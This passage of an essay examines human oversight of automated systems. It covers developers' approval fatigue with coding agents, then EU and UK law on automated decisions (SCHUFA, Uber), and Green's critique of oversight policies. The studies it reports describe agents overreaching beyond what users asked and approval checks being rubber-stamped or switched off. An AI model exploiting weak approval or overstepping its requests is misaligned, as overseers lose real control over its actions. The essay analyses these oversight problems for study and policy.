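In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one approval request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, an automated check it offers to replace the requests.

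An independent experiment found more resistance, though with different people and milder risks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action separately approved 40.3% of the actions that went too far. They had only 18 decisions to make, so the number of requests can't fully explain these approvals.

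Another group in Yan's experiment could write rules in advance that allowed an action, prohibited it or required the agent to request approval. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the group let through about 20 percentage points more of the excessive actions. Of the group's 140 rules, 114 required approval, and its members then mostly approved the requests.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than they were when tested with the planted command. Of the 107 practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to approve every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

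Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about reviewing code and approving agent actions for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The survey can't show why, but knowing about the danger evidently did not ensure that developers read the requests closely.

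Many developers turn off permission requests when they get too many. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. Requests can also be impossible to judge. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

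Developers who turn off approval requests may still be supervising the agent. An Anthropic usage study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong, which works only if they notice the problem before it does damage.

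Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users who reject a plan probably just want a better one. But a developer reviews a plan once, in ordinary language, and it concerns what she wants, which she knows better than the agent does. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her *E* is high for the plan and low for the fortieth command.

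In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, where it now handles most requests without asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Who could slow the flow

At the company He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a single target for the whole organisation and chose to measure it in merged pull requests. Reviewing a colleague's change added nothing to a developer's own total, and delaying it lowered the colleague's. The target alone did not determine the pace of work, since output rose mainly as developers adopted the tools, but it gave them a reason to produce more code and no matching reason to read it.

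Reviewers could formally refuse any change that reached them, and the longer queue suggests that some kept reading at their old speed. This did not slow the company's output much, because managers could let changes bypass the queue. The later shift to automatic approval also left slow reviewers with fewer changes to hold back. The developers' records of code and tool use can't show whether any of them objected to the target or tried to bargain over it, as LogisticsCorp's works council did over sensor data.

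Braverman's account of deskilling fits these engineers only partly. They still decide what to build, but the machine now carries out the work. Wu and colleagues found that 83% of developers thought agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. One described a shift from "actively writing code to mostly reviewing and editing code". Developers who found supervision more demanding tended to report less satisfaction with their work.

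He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review. Reviewers could meet a coverage target by approving changes without comment. Planting a few faulty changes would show whether they were reading the code, as planted claims would for Cigna's medical directors.

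## What courts and laws count as meaningful human involvement

EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, including automated decisions on loan applications. A bank can avoid those restrictions by having a person take part, so judges and regulators have had to work out how much that person must do.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the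 person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

These protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank's software rejects an applicant and nobody looks at the file, the bank needs one of the three grounds and must give him an explanation. If a loan officer clicks to confirm the rejection, and the click counts as human involvement, Article 22 does not apply. The bank must still follow the GDPR's general rules, but the applicant loses the specific right to have a person reconsider.

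The distinction between fully and partly automated decisions does not match the risks very well. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, pointed out that both carry many of the same risks of discrimination, because people may blindly follow a computer's recommendation. European data protection regulators tried to address this in guidelines the same year, which said that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

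### SCHUFA: a score can be the decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

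In December 2023 the court answered that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) breaks Article 22 into three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
2. It must rest solely on automated processing. Software had produced the score, so this condition was met.
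3. It must have legal effects or affect the person significantly. Here the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank could not explain the score either, because a lender generally does not know how the bureau calculated it.

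The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covered it. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law provided one, since it regulated the use of a score but not its production.

According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it was enough for the court that bank staff followed the scores in almost all credit decisions, even if people were involved. This is slightly too broad because the finding concerned refusals after low scores. If a loan officer agrees with the score on 990 of 1,000 applications, how often she refuses applicants with low scores still depends on which ten applications she disagrees on.

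| Low scores among 1,000 applications | Her ten overrides | Low scores that end in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Approves ten people with low scores | 290 of 300 (97%) |
| 300 | Refuses ten people with high scores | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| 20 | Approves ten people with low scores | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Her agreement rate is 99% in every row, but in the last row a low score does not determine her decision. The court did not say what percentage counts as "almost all", and it did not need to, because it relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding.

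The German traffic-light systems, in which front-desk staff have practically no discretion over a red case, look close to what the court described. But banks calculate many of those ratings themselves and can explain them, so the argument about a gap is weaker there. The ruling leaves open whether an in-house score counts as a decision before an officer sees it.

### Uber: two reviewers and no evidence

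Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers because it had concluded that they were committing fraud. The drivers lost their income from the app, and nobody at Uber spoke to them first. They argued that software had made the decisions.

Uber replied that people had made the deactivation decisions. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of fraud rules, and two members of a risk team then reviewed the case under protocols that required them to weigh other facts. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the court found human intervention because two employees had to agree on a deactivation.

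The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber claimed that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but had not shown that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The judges noted that Uber could give no examples or numbers of cases in which staff had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then based their decision on that conversation.

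Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, describes the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling as one of three linked judgments in favour of drivers for Uber and Ola Cabs. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information that would explain decisions about drivers, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

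The two Amsterdam courts considered the same arrangement, in which two people had to approve each deactivation. The first court was satisfied by this requirement, which gave the reviewers formal authority. The second wanted proof that their approval had made a difference, which is close to what Aghion and Tirole meant by real authority. It also looked for contact between the reviewers and the driver. A fraud rule may flag a detour, but only the driver can explain that the road was closed, so reviewers who never call the driver are unlikely to learn anything that isn't already in the software's data.

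The appeal court's approach puts a careful reviewer in a difficult position if the software is very accurate, because she may investigate every case, agree each time, and have no reversals to show the judges. Notes on what she examined and on her calls to drivers would help her more than a count of overrides.

In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal court's order to explain its decisions about two drivers. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days of delay, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023).

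In a simpler case, with no human reviewers' work to assess, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to the summary in *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator, CNIL. Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It called the fine disproportionate, saying that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, and said it would appeal.

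### Four elements in later laws

Under the European regulators' guidelines, a reviewer needs authority, competence and information. The evidence on loan queues and batch signing suggests that reviewers also need time. Lawmakers have since written several definitions of meaningful human involvement, which differ on all four requirements.

The UK changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that British organisations may now make solely automated decisions by default. The old restriction now applies only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. A decision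 counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act lets a minister define that phrase further.

Sargeant and colleagues point out that this gives firms an incentive to add a reviewer. Once the reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful, the safeguards no longer apply. The applicant also loses the right to meaningful information about the tool's logic, because the Act grants that right only for decisions covered by the safeguards. A firm could therefore avoid both obligations by adding a reviewer who does very little, unless the regulator or a court looks closely at her work.

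The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set a stricter test in its AI guidance, written for the old Article 22. Reviewers should take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and weigh all the available data along with other relevant factors. The regulator has been revising its guidance to fit the new Act, and what "meaningful human involvement" means in practice will largely depend on how much of that test the regulator keeps.

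California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision technology in September 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules cover tools that replace or substantially replace a person's judgement in significant decisions such as hiring, housing and lending. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the tool's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. However, many consumer loans fall outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law.

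The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. It requires a person to make any decision to suspend or terminate an account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems effectively, and those people need competence, training and the authority to override the system. Platforms must also give workers a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts of a decision, which Uber's drivers did not have.

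The EU AI Act classifies evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

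| | Authority | Competence | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22 | To change the decision | Yes | No minimum | All relevant data |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| UK regulator's guidance | To go against the recommendation | Yes | No minimum | Available data and other relevant factors |
| California | To make or change the decision | Must know how to interpret the output | No minimum | The output and other relevant information |
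| Platform Work Directive | To override the system | Yes, with training | Enough staff for effective oversight | A contact person can hear the worker's account |
| AI Act | To disregard or reverse the output | Yes, with training | "Necessary support", no minimum | The system's limits and how to read its output |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time, and only the directive directly addresses staffing. The directive is also the only one that openly addresses the consequences reviewers may face for an override, since it protects overseers from dismissal and discipline for doing their job. The AI Act's reference to "support" might protect a reviewer whose employer penalises overrides, but a court would have to decide that. McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that the Act requires a person with competence, training and authority, but that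 nobody explains exactly how companies should provide one or how the rule will be enforced.

One advantage of the AI Act over the UK and California rules is that a lender cannot escape it by adding a token reviewer. A credit-scoring system remains high-risk whether or not a person signs off on its output.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. Under this wording, a bank could claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it easier to run a lending process without staff, but the proposal keeps the word "solely". A separate law postponed the AI Act's duties and did not change Article 22.

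### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

All of these laws assume that a reviewer with enough authority and competence will protect people from a tool's mistakes. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, disputed this in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. His argument has five steps:

1. The policies rely on people to judge a tool's advice, correct its errors and supply what it has missed.
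2. Experiments show that people are bad at this. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice and cannot tell how accurate the tool is.
3. The policies therefore give little real protection.
4. They also make flawed tools acceptable, because an agency can answer objections to a tool by pointing to the person who has the last word.
5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person, and the agency and the vendor avoid it.

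He concluded that governments should move "from human oversight to institutional oversight" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before starting.

The second step is the most open to dispute. Allegheny County's screeners caught many wrong scores, and about a tenth of the bail judges did better than their algorithm. Sargeant and colleagues take the bail study as a reason for pessimism, because most of the overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. They mistakenly describe the study as evidence about lenders. They also note that nobody knows how to identify the good decision-makers in advance.

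These counterexamples show that "people cannot oversee algorithms" is too strong as a general claim. They count less against Green's remedy, which would require an agency to produce evidence before using a tool. The screeners had the original records, time to read them and experience from before the tool. The agency would need to show that its own staff had the same advantages, and a call centre with two minutes per case could not show this.

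Kandikatla and Radeljić answer the problem by matching the form of oversight to the risk. A person would approve each output where errors could do serious harm, and would only monitor the system where the stakes are low. They add that overseers need rigorous training and enough independence to challenge the tool. This is a sensible way to allocate staff, but they demonstrate it by classifying examples from banking, education and healthcare, without testing whether overseers would catch errors. Classifying examples cannot refute Green's second step, which is a claim about how people behave as overseers.

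Better screens might help as well. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling predictions about which the model is unsure. One withholds the prediction and leaves the person to decide alone. The other shows it with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted probability *p* of repayment is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a prediction, in bits, is 1 when the predicted chance of repaying, *p*, is 50%, about 0.47 when *p* is 90% and about 0.08 when *p* is 99%. A bank that flagged every prediction with entropy above 0.47 would warn its officers about applicants whose *p* is between 10% and 90%.

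The choice between the two designs has legal consequences. Models tend to be less certain about groups with thin credit histories. If the bank withholds uncertain predictions, more applicants from those groups will wait longer and depend on the judgement of whichever officer they get. That could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act unless the bank can justify it. Sargeant and colleagues think flagging them is legally safer because everyone goes through the same process, but they present no experiment and say the effect on decision quality is uncertain. An officer might also read a flag on a favourable prediction as a reason to refuse.

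A 2016 ruling of the Wisconsin Supreme Court illustrates Green's fourth step, that oversight makes flawed tools acceptable. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending whose calculation is a trade secret, in sentencing. It required that the score not be the sole basis for the sentence, that judges use their own judgement, and that the report carry five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges sceptical, because the judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and have already seen the score.

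The Uber appeal is evidence that a requirement for human involvement can expose a token reviewer as well as excuse one. The requirement gave the drivers a way to challenge the process, and Uber could not rely on its reviewers once judges asked what they had done. But this happened only after drivers had sued and appealed, and people who cannot afford to do that will rarely find out how their reviewer worked.

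UK law already imposes something like Green's institutional duty on public bodies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased, or that an officer had trusted it too much. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate in advance.

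### An officer who agrees 99 times in 100

A loan officer might receive 100 files a day, each with a recommendation, and agree with 99 of them. She is trained to use the tool and may overrule it without permission. In the invented timings used earlier for a bank's queue, an override takes 25 minutes, a check that ends in agreement takes 10, and signing without checking takes 2. In a 420-minute day, she can check about 25 files, including the one she overrides, and must sign the other 75 unread.

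| Test | What it examines | The 25 files she checks | The 75 she only signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How often a low score ends in refusal | Depends on her overrides | The same |
| Uber appeal | Evidence of what the reviewer did | Involved, if her notes show it | Symbolic |
| EU guidelines and UK regulator's guidance | Authority, competence and use of the data | Involved | Not involved |
| California | Interpretation, analysis and authority | Involved | Not involved |
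| AI Act, Article 26 | Whom the bank assigned to oversee the tool | Probably satisfied | Probably satisfied |

The answers differ because the tests depend on different facts. SCHUFA concerns the pattern across many applicants, so the result is the same whether the officer read a file closely or never opened it. If the score came from an outside bureau and she refuses nearly everyone with a low one, the bureau has made an automated decision about all of them. The ruling protects the applicant's right to an explanation, which he needs just as much when the officer has been careful. It may still seem unfair to a careful officer with an accurate tool, who ought to agree with it nearly every time.

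The guidelines and California's rules apply to each decision separately, so her competence doesn't help the 75 applicants whose files she didn't open. The AI Act mainly requires the bank to choose a suitable person and a tool that she can overrule. The bank could formally meet those duties while giving her 210 files a day, though a regulator might argue that someone with two minutes per file lacks the "necessary support".

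In the EU, the bank would need a legal ground for the 75 decisions and would have to offer a human review of each. In the UK, it could lawfully automate most of them if it gave those applicants the safeguards. The 25 applicants whose files she read would not be entitled to the safeguards, because a person had already reviewed their applications.

None of the 100 applicants can tell which group they are in, and a regulator can't tell from the agreement rate either. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that firms log how uncertain the model was, whether the screen showed a warning, whether the reviewer agreed, and why. They think that requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement is probably the strongest protection against rubber-stamping. If the reviewer took five minutes to write each reason, her 99 agreements alone would take 495 minutes, so the bank would have to send her fewer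 files.
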